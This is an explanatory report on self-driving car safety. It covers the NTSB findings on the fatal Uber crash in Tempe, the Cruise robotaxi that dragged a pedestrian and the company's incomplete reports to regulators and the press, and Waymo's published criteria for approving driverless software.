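The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

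Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the board named the safety driver as the cause even though it accepted the evidence on complacency. The objection has force, since the board itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. But complacency doesn't fully explain her conduct. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't simply drift during a dull drive. I think the board was right about what she did, but the order of its findings understates Uber's part. If Uber had replaced her, it would have been just as unable to spot another distracted driver.

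### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Arizona to require companies that want to test to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

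The other two recommendations went to NHTSA. The agency invited developers to publish safety self-assessments covering 12 topics, but it neither required nor evaluated them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, although 62 had California testing permits. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after the crash. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require the assessments and to judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the safety driver.

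NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter to the board, writing that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

That is a reasonable argument against scoring the software, but a weak one against requiring a report. A reviewer doesn't need an agreed measure of perception to notice that a company has no safety plan, or that it has one person in the car and no regular checks on that person. A report alone might still not have revealed the problem, because Uber's phone and drug-testing policies would have looked good on paper. A reviewer would have had to ask for evidence that the company enforced them.

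The Standing General Order has required crash reports since 2021, but these arrive after the harm. The safety case that California now requires is closer to what the board wanted. Pennsylvania acted sooner, with guidance in July 2018 that called for a second person in the car above 25 mph unless the safety driver had enhanced training. Officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state did so, and officials sent every application back for more information.

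### The end of Uber ATG

Uber stopped all road testing after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state on March 26, and Uber closed the Tempe operation in May. The company reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car now had two people in front and a camera that monitored the safety driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The software now kept an object's past positions when it relabeled the object, accounted for possible jaywalking and no longer held back the brakes in an emergency. Uber also created a safety department independent of the development teams and let any employee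 request a halt to testing. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber made most of these changes within nine months of the crash, which suggests it could have made many of them beforehand.

Prosecutors said in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

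Uber had expected to finish its safety management system by 2024. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

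## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian after it had stopped?

Uber's test car had a person aboard who could have braked, but Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016, began carrying passengers without a safety driver in September 2021. On the night of October 2, 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again with her underneath. It was carrying out a maneuver that Cruise had designed to make it safer after a crash, and investigators found no broken part or software fault.

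### How Cruise judged its cars ready

On paper, Cruise had much of what Uber had lacked. According to The Robot Report, Cruise's November 2022 safety report described a company-wide safety management system and an independent safety review board. General Motors told investors it wanted Cruise to deliver self-driving services as soon as possible, but that safety would remain "the gating metric".

Cruise's main public evidence was a comparison with human drivers. Cruise (2023) reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The human figures came from a study of 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in the city, which found one crash every 15,414 miles, including scrapes too minor to report to the police. This was a fairer benchmark than a national average.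 Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023), published five days before the October crash, raised the 54% figure to 65% because the finished study put the human crash rate higher than first estimated.

Cruise also reported 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, but this figure was much weaker. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* shows that the company assumed human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes. For its own cars, Cruise staff judged each collision individually. They would probably not have counted the October crash against Cruise, since another driver started it.

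Cruise acknowledged that a million miles gave it limited statistical power but still called the results "compelling evidence." Chen and Shladover, by contrast, found more crashes per mile for Cruise than for human ride-hail drivers, but their samples were too small to show which was safer. IIHS couldn't determine this either, because it had mileage only for Waymo.

Even an accurate crash rate would not have revealed the problem that emerged in October. Five of the 36 collisions in Cruise's first million driverless miles involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside a vehicle, and in all five the Cruise car was standing still. The record therefore included no case of a moving Cruise car hitting a person, and no evidence of what the software would do after such a collision.

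Cruise relied on remote assistance for situations its software couldn't handle. Staff in Arizona could advise a car but not steer it. They didn't watch the cars continuously and stepped in only when a car requested help (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). The arrangement therefore worked only if the software could detect when it needed help.

Cruise expected its driverless mileage to double by the middle of 2023 and then keep growing "exponentially". It had already expanded to Austin and Phoenix.

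### Warnings from the street

The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that by August 16 it had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars. Most were unexpected stops, often in intersections or on bus routes. The count came from complaints, so it doesn't show how frequently incidents occurred, and the city believed many went unreported. The city also credited Cruise with obeying speed limits.

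The fire department alone had filed more than 43 reports. Cruise cars had driven over fire hoses and into emergency scenes. On July 26, a car entered the scene of an active fire, and remote staff took 30 minutes to direct it out. Two days later, firefighters waited 17 minutes for another car to clear a lane. Crews often couldn't speak to anyone through the car, so they had to pass messages over the city's emergency radio.

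Sometimes many cars stopped at once. In June 2022, 13 of them blocked Gough Street, and Cruise took hours to remove them. Cruise told NHTSA in March 2023 that it had made improvements and had seen no cluster of similar size since. The city then recorded two clusters of eight or more cars in May, and on August 11, ten cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach. Cruise first blamed a music festival more than four miles away for overloading the phone network. Five days later it said that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars, which had reacted as if it had been in a crash. The city doubted that a single touch could explain stalled cars on two different streets.

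Cruise's comparison with human drivers counted only collisions, so it left out failures such as stalling in front of a fire engine. The city knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on these failures.

On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could already give free driverless rides throughout the city, day and night, but could charge only in a limited area between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that the city would have to explain why fares alone would cause an expansion. One plausible answer is that companies have more reason to add cars that earn money, and Cruise did scale up after the vote.

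The city had asked the CPUC to create readiness metrics, publish the results for 30 days before any expansion, and allow the fleet to grow only in set steps. CPUC staff set the city's protest aside in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) as a policy objection and an attempt to reopen an earlier decision. They reviewed Cruise's plan for protecting its passengers, which barely addressed the risk to people outside the car. Cruise argued that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the DMV.

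The commissioners voted 3-1. The dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes, and asked for a delay until November. Mission Local (2023) reported that John Reynolds, who voted with the majority, had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself.

A week later, a Cruise car went through a green light into the path of a fire truck crossing with its lights and siren on. The car's passenger went to the hospital by ambulance with what Cruise called "non-severe injuries". Cruise said buildings had hidden the cross street, according to Tech Brew (2023). The DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, as reported in Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

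Cruise complied and kept preparing to launch in Los Angeles and other cities. The cap meant fewer chances for something to go wrong, but the cars still on the road ran software with the same weaknesses.

### The crash, second by second

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the October crash and filed the result with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024) warned that the public version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the scattered timelines in the same material into one and drew much harsher conclusions (Koopman, 2024).

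The Cruise car, with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against her signal.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
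| −4.7 | She stops there, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
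| +8.8 | The car stops for good, 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing in front of it. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating toward someone in a crosswalk was still inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety, though that wording is open to dispute. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about twice as far from her when she landed and could have stopped in time, even with the same delay in braking.

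The software tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route. It did not account for the Nissan hitting her or for where she might go afterward. After the Nissan struck her, the software began to lose track of her. It eventually braked for an unidentified obstacle, which Cruise had programmed it to treat as a possible person.

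Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. That standard is harsh because it allows the software no time to react. The software took about half a second, and Koopman accepts that some delay is unavoidable, though a shorter one would probably have reduced the harm.

The software had a better opportunity earlier, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted then. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment for braking. Exponent also estimated that human drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time. That is a fair defense of a human driver,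 but a weaker one for a computer whose makers cite fast reactions as a reason to trust it.

### How a safety feature made things worse

When a driverless car can't safely continue a trip, its software tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, nobody has to show that the risk is as low as possible. San Francisco complained that many of Cruise's stops created "unusual hazards" because the cars stopped across traffic lanes. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to move, and after a crash someone may be under the wheels.

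Cruise's software chose between these options based on how severe it rated a collision. For the most dangerous kinds, the car made an emergency stop and stayed put. For others, it moved to the edge of the road, which Cruise called an "outermost lane stop". The software classified this collision as one of the less dangerous kinds.

The software used the object's last known position to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected little of the woman except a raised leg bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel had run over her.

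A map error then removed another chance to keep the car still. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was meant to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabeled on Cruise's map, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

The car contacted remote assistance, but its software didn't wait for a response before moving the car again, about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them as part of a person.

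The pullover could have continued for as much as 100 feet, but it ended after 20 because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement. This made one wheel turn out of step with the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a mechanical problem and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries, which Koopman believes the dragging undoubtedly made much worse.

The public version of Exponent's report doesn't explain why Cruise let the car move so soon. Koopman suggests the company may have been responding to complaints about blocked lanes. If so, it accepted a rare but much more serious danger to reduce a frequent nuisance. Waiting for a human to look would usually have taken seconds, although the North Beach stalls showed that cars could wait a long time for help.

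### "An insane hypothetical"

Cruise argued that its car had been caught up in a crash that someone else caused. The police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, "most at fault", and also cited the pedestrian for crossing against the signal. Cruise said it was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", and staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

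Koopman replies that other people will always start crashes, and that a driverless car has to respond reasonably when they do. A struck pedestrian landing in the next lane is foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events isn't. Rarity is a poor defense for a company that plans to grow. One crash can't establish a rate, but an event that happened once every five million miles would happen about three times a month in a fleet that drove as much as Waymo's does now.

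Cruise's argument is strong for the first impact, which many human drivers would also have failed to avoid, but very weak for the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. To stay still after the crash, the software needed only a rule against moving after hitting a possible person until somebody had established where that person was. Such a rule would not have required the software to foresee the Nissan's part in the crash.

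Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that it had ample warning from incidents in which its cars stalled or blocked fire crews. A safety driver can fail to see a pedestrian ahead, as the Uber crash showed, but even an inattentive one would probably have felt the Cruise car run over somebody and could have kept it from moving again.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars would now remain stationary after a similar crash.

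## What did Cruise leave out, and what did the omission cost?

When the Cruise car stopped on the night of October 2, 2023, the woman was trapped underneath it. Over the next day, Cruise staff described the crash to federal, state and city officials and to the press. In nearly all these conversations, they said that another car had knocked her into the Cruise car's path, but left out that their own car had then dragged her 20 feet.

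The most detailed account of that day comes from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to find out what employees had told the government. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024.

### Who knew about the dragging

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving. One later told a Cruise employee that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise didn't interview them until more than a week later, and Quinn Emanuel never did. The firm learned of them only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December, and then one declined to talk and the other didn't reply.

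Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it minor, based on what the remote staff had passed on. The team didn't raise the rating to the most serious level until 11:31 p.m. By then a contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car stood.

The executives who joined the emergency call around midnight were mostly worried about the news. Early reports blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan that had hit the woman first. "We are drowning," one vice president wrote. Cruise had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting her, but it ended before the Cruise car pulled over. At 12:16 a.m., the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was misleading because the car had then pulled over, but the people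 who wrote the statement didn't know that yet.

They could have found out two hours later, at 2:14 a.m., when a 45-second video showing the dragging from nine of the car's cameras was ready. But Cruise's system alerted nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data at 6:28. In the meantime, Cruise's director of systems integrity had worked out what happened from the remote assistance data. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in an emergency chat channel of 77 employees that the car had moved again with the pedestrian apparently under it. Staff discussed this at two meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45, which had 109 attendees in total, not counting people in five conference rooms.

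Engineers and safety staff asked at a leadership meeting that afternoon whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify grounding the fleet. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for another three weeks, running the same software as the car that had dragged the pedestrian.

### What each audience learned

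Cruise planned to play the full video in its meetings with officials and wait for questions. Staff described this as letting "the video speak for itself".

| Audience | What it saw on October 3 | What Cruise said that day about the dragging | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the car moved again | Nothing | That afternoon |
| California DMV | Disputed | Nothing | October 13 |
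| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked | Watched it on October 3 |
| CPUC | No video | Nothing | October 19 |
| Reporters | A clip that ended at the impact | Nothing | Never |

Before the call with NHTSA, Cruise's team prepared answers to the questions it expected. According to an employee's notes, the deputy general counsel thought the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly" and that Cruise would need to explain it. The team chose to show the full video so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball". But the engineer presenting it was at home with a poor internet connection, and the video kept freezing. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and didn't restart it.

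The NHTSA officials asked whether the remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. Someone then said that the worst thing to do would be to move the car with a person under it. Accounts differ on whether the engineer or an official said it first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still for the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already moved with her underneath. A Cruise lawyer on the call later told a colleague that the video had cut out before that point, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the complete version. Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m.

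The DMV and Cruise still disagree about what the DMV saw. The department maintains that the footage ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees in the meeting said they had played the full video, but one remembered it as the DMV did, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer didn't resolve the disagreement. Ten days after the meeting, Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, without the low front cameras that gave the clearest view of the dragging. According to Cruise staff, an official objected that this wasn't the video the department had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That suggests Cruise played the nine-camera file on October 3, but it doesn't show that the video played to the end without freezing.

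The disagreement matters less because nobody from Cruise told the DMV in words about the dragging. At most, someone mentioned that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition".

City officials saw the video that afternoon without technical trouble. A fire official noticed that the car stopped and then moved again, and asked to see it once more. The officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting had never seen the full video, and one compared the second movement to a "jolt of lightning". People who hadn't known about the movement noticed it readily, so DMV officials would probably have noticed it too if the video had played properly for them, unless they looked away. Some Cruise staff believed the DMV officials did look away, out of shock.

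The CPUC received only a phone call. Its analyst swore in a declaration that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not offer any video (CPUC, 2023). The representative recalled that he offered the video and she declined. Cruise's internal messages, including one from October 10, before the dispute began, partly support his version. In neither account did he mention the dragging.

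Cruise's omission was most clearly deliberate in its dealings with reporters. At the 6:45 a.m. meeting, senior leaders knew that the car had moved again and discussed whether to correct the company's public statement. They left it unchanged because they thought editing it would hurt their credibility. One employee described the mood as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". The communications team kept showing reporters the shortened clip and repeating the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it.

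On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a claim by Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise chose not to respond, and Forbes published the claim the next day. Cruise's vice president of communications had argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Even if it had no such obligation, Cruise should not have kept giving reporters a statement it knew was misleading. Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging on October 24, the day it lost its permits.

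### Who approved the written reports

Federal rules required Cruise to send NHTSA a written report within a day and an update after ten days. Companies filling in the form are asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A Cruise paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, drafted the first report and asked the deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve it. According to Koopman, company messages show that both approved a draft that left the dragging out. The deputy general counsel had attended that morning's preparation for the NHTSA call, where the car's second movement was the "biggest issue".

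Reviewers did edit other parts of the draft, changing "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her and adding that she had passed "completely" through the car's lane before the Nissan hit her. Some employees later told Quinn Emanuel they had thought the form covered only the collision itself. That is hard to accept because the instructions explicitly call for post-crash details.

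The second report repeated the omission because of an ordinary misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning no news about the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this to cover both questions and reported that there were no updates. Cruise required a lawyer's approval only if the paralegal decided that something had changed, so nobody checked the report.

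Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on November 3, after General Motors pressed it to do so, though one Cruise lawyer thought this unnecessary because the forthcoming recall notice would cover it. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement over these reports, records that Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the review shows that the October reports weren't the only incomplete ones.

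### Did Cruise mean to deceive its regulators?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Senior leaders missed key meetings. Different employees briefed different agencies, and some of those employees had not watched the full video. The firm criticized Cruise's dealings with the press more harshly, writing that executives had wrongly thought it acceptable to keep giving reporters inaccurate information.

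Its main argument about regulators is that Cruise would hardly have sent NHTSA the complete video within hours if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. The timing supports this, since NHTSA had the file about an hour before Cruise submitted the written report that omitted the dragging.

But planning to answer officials' questions is different from planning to volunteer the information. Cruise's staff knew that the video had failed on the NHTSA call, but nobody followed up to explain what the officials had missed. Interviewees also described, mostly second-hand, an employee who was relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". The firm reasoned that relief afterwards doesn't prove an intent to deceive beforehand. That is true, but the relief does suggest that some employees knew what officials had missed and were content not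 to tell them.

The investigation was also limited in ways that favored the firm's clients. Its lawyers interviewed no regulators, although the main factual dispute was over what the DMV had seen. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that the firm represented General Motors as well as Cruise. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, he observed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. The report credits General Motors with urging the November correction but does not name or quote anyone there. Smith also argued that the firm was too lenient about Cruise's dealings with the press, since Cruise had clearly misled the public and at some point had begun to do so intentionally.

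San Francisco's transport agency told the CPUC that the report was not "an accurate or complete accounting". Its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) objected to the use of the city meeting as evidence of Cruise's good faith. The objection has some merit, because Cruise confirmed the dragging at that meeting only after officials had seen it for themselves.

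Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise admitted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the crash investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the false record was the one-day report, which Cruise also failed to correct in its ten-day update. Companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial, and the charge doesn't identify which employee had the intent. Still, Cruise can't treat Quinn Emanuel's finding as conclusive after admitting to an offense that includes intent.

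### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately on October 24, 2023. It said the car's behavior after the crash suggested that Cruise's other driverless cars could be dangerous to pedestrians. It also said Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made it harder for the department to judge the risk. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. Within days it paused driverless operations in every other city, and in early November it recalled its 950 cars.

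Vogt resigned, and in December 2023 Cruise announced that it would lay off 24% of its staff. By January 2024, 11 employees who had some part in briefing regulators had left. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, for $8 million according to SFist (2024).

On December 1, the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face a penalty. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the commission accused the company of withholding a full account for 15 days and then misleading the public by claiming to have shared information "proactively". It noted that misleading the commission, even unintentionally, breaks its rules.

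Fortune (2023) reported that the penalty could reach about $1.5 million, or 15 days at $100,000 a day, the highest rate cited in the ruling. Cruise offered $75,000. The judge asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, based on the $7,500 daily maximum for companies licensed to carry passengers for hire (CPUC). Cruise agreed to pay $112,500, and the settlement took effect as a formal decision on June 20, 2024 (CPUC, 2024). The commission declined the city's request for an independent investigation.

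On September 30, 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for Cruise (Fortune, 2024). The settlement also placed Cruise under at least two years of closer supervision. Every 90 days, the company had to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. It also had to tell NHTSA which safety benchmarks it needed to meet before maintaining or expanding its service, and which results would lead it to cut back. NHTSA required Cruise to disclose these criteria, which were in effect its release thresholds, but didn't set them.

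The agreement with federal prosecutors followed on November 14, 2024 (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*). Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and promised to run a safety compliance program. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years.

### How much of the collapse came from the omission?

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the three government penalties, which total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company the size of General Motors.

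According to Koopman, the failure to communicate, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Events in the weeks before the suspension partly support him. As late as October 16, a DMV official told Cruise that the department wanted to close out the incident before moving on to the company's plans for a larger fleet. That same day, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. A week later, Cruise's political consultant relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it believed it hadn't seen the full video.

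Even with full disclosure, Cruise might have lost its permits. The DMV had already made Cruise halve its fleet in August, and it gave the car's behavior after the crash as one of two grounds for the suspension. Of the eight requirements it set for getting the permits back, five concerned the cause of the crash and the safety of the cars, and only two concerned the missing information. A company that disclosed the same defect could well have faced a suspension or a recall.

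The omission probably did more to prolong Cruise's shutdown than to cause it. A month after the crash, Cruise had a software update ready that would have kept the car still. The DMV could test the update, but it also depended on Cruise to report the next serious failure accurately, and the update couldn't restore its confidence that Cruise would do so.

On December 10, 2024, more than a year after the crash, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and concentrate on driver assistance for personally owned cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The business would have needed that time and money even without the crash or the omission, and General Motors might have made the same decision. But Cruise had spent the intervening year without fares from a driverless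 service, while Waymo kept expanding.

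## How does Waymo decide that a new version may drive without a human?

In 2025, Waymo published the procedure it uses to decide whether a new version of its software may carry passengers without a driver. It listed twelve criteria and described the groups of staff who apply them, but did not publish the numbers a version has to reach. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, no robotaxi company had previously shared this much detail about its safety processes.

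### From early tests to a written procedure

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, began in 2009, and some of its early test systems relied on a person to step in. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) says this experience convinced the company to aim for Level 4. Waymo therefore built a driverless taxi service instead of selling driver assistance to car owners. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo still calls improving a driver assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". That view suits Waymo's business, but it is partly supported by the Uber crash, in which the safety driver was inattentive.

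Waymo began carrying passengers in the Phoenix area in 2017. By early 2020, it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week there, 5% to 10% of them driverless. In an application for driverless operation, Waymo wrote that its driverless cars stayed within a defined area where it had already tested them extensively. By the end of September 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million self-driving miles, including 74,000 without a safety driver.

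The following month, as it opened driverless rides to the public, Waymo published its safety framework, which covers its testing methods and how managers act on the results. Webb, Smith and colleagues described a policy of "purposeful gradualism", in which the company starts with a small area and little driving, then expands if the cars perform as expected. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo argues that these methods are good enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria.

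The standard that Waymo applies throughout is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from the title of the 2025 paper. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would consider it unacceptable in the circumstances. With its criteria, Waymo tries to turn this standard into something its staff can check.

### The twelve criteria

Each Waymo approval covers specific software and hardware on a specific vehicle, for one service, in named places and at a stated scale. Waymo runs a new review before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The table groups the criteria by subject.

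| Subject | Waymo's criteria | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and security | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether staff have analyzed hazards and possible attacks, and whether the system meets its requirements |
| Simulated conflicts | Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes that other road users start |
| Predicted collisions | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against the human benchmark |
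| People outside cars | Vulnerable road user interactions | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Traffic law | Rules of the road compliance | Test scores and rates of violations for the rules that apply |
| Blocked traffic | Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops improperly, delays others or gets stranded |
| Severe events | High severity assessment | How the car handles situations that could cause serious injury |
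| Open issues | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | How much harm each known problem could cause, and whether staff are resolving problems on time |
| Field monitoring | Field safety | Whether Waymo can detect new dangers on the road and act on them |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, and others measure whether Waymo's staff have done their work properly. A version could drive well in tests and still fail the criteria because engineers hadn't finished analyzing what happens when a component breaks.

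For collision avoidance testing, engineers simulate thousands of situations in which the car must brake or steer immediately because someone else has done something dangerous. They draw these situations from crash databases, studies of ordinary driving and Waymo's own logs. They compare the car with a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger, which is a tougher standard than the human average in crash statistics. In each situation, the car gains credit if it does better than the simulated human, by avoiding a crash or having a less severe one, and loses credit if it does worse. Each group of similar situations has its own minimum passing score.

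Because Waymo sets passing scores for groups of situations, a car can pass while doing worse than the human model in some individual situations. The test also leaves out conflicts that the car starts. Because the test scores collisions and their severity, it would probably have missed the most serious failure in the Cruise crash, which was what the car did after it stopped.

Waymo needs the criterion for predicted collisions because a new version has no driverless record of its own. Engineers replay logs of past drives with the new software in control. They also test it on the road with a safety driver and simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, as Waymo did before its 2020 launch. From the real and simulated collisions and near misses, they estimate a crash rate for each level of severity. They compare these rates with the human benchmark and with earlier versions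 to see whether the software has become worse at anything.

Simulation is much faster than waiting for crashes. Waymo was already simulating millions of driverless miles a day in 2020, and it uses test tracks to check that simulated braking matches real braking. Simulated people are harder to check. Webb and colleagues acknowledged "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how humans would react and how well they drive.

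Waymo's criterion for blocked traffic covers the kind of stall that Cruise's crash comparison left out. Waymo sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and strandings (where staff have to retrieve the car), and considers whether a stop happens near a fast road. The targets also depend on the planned fleet size, which makes sense because a stall rate that is a nuisance with ten cars can be a serious problem with a thousand.

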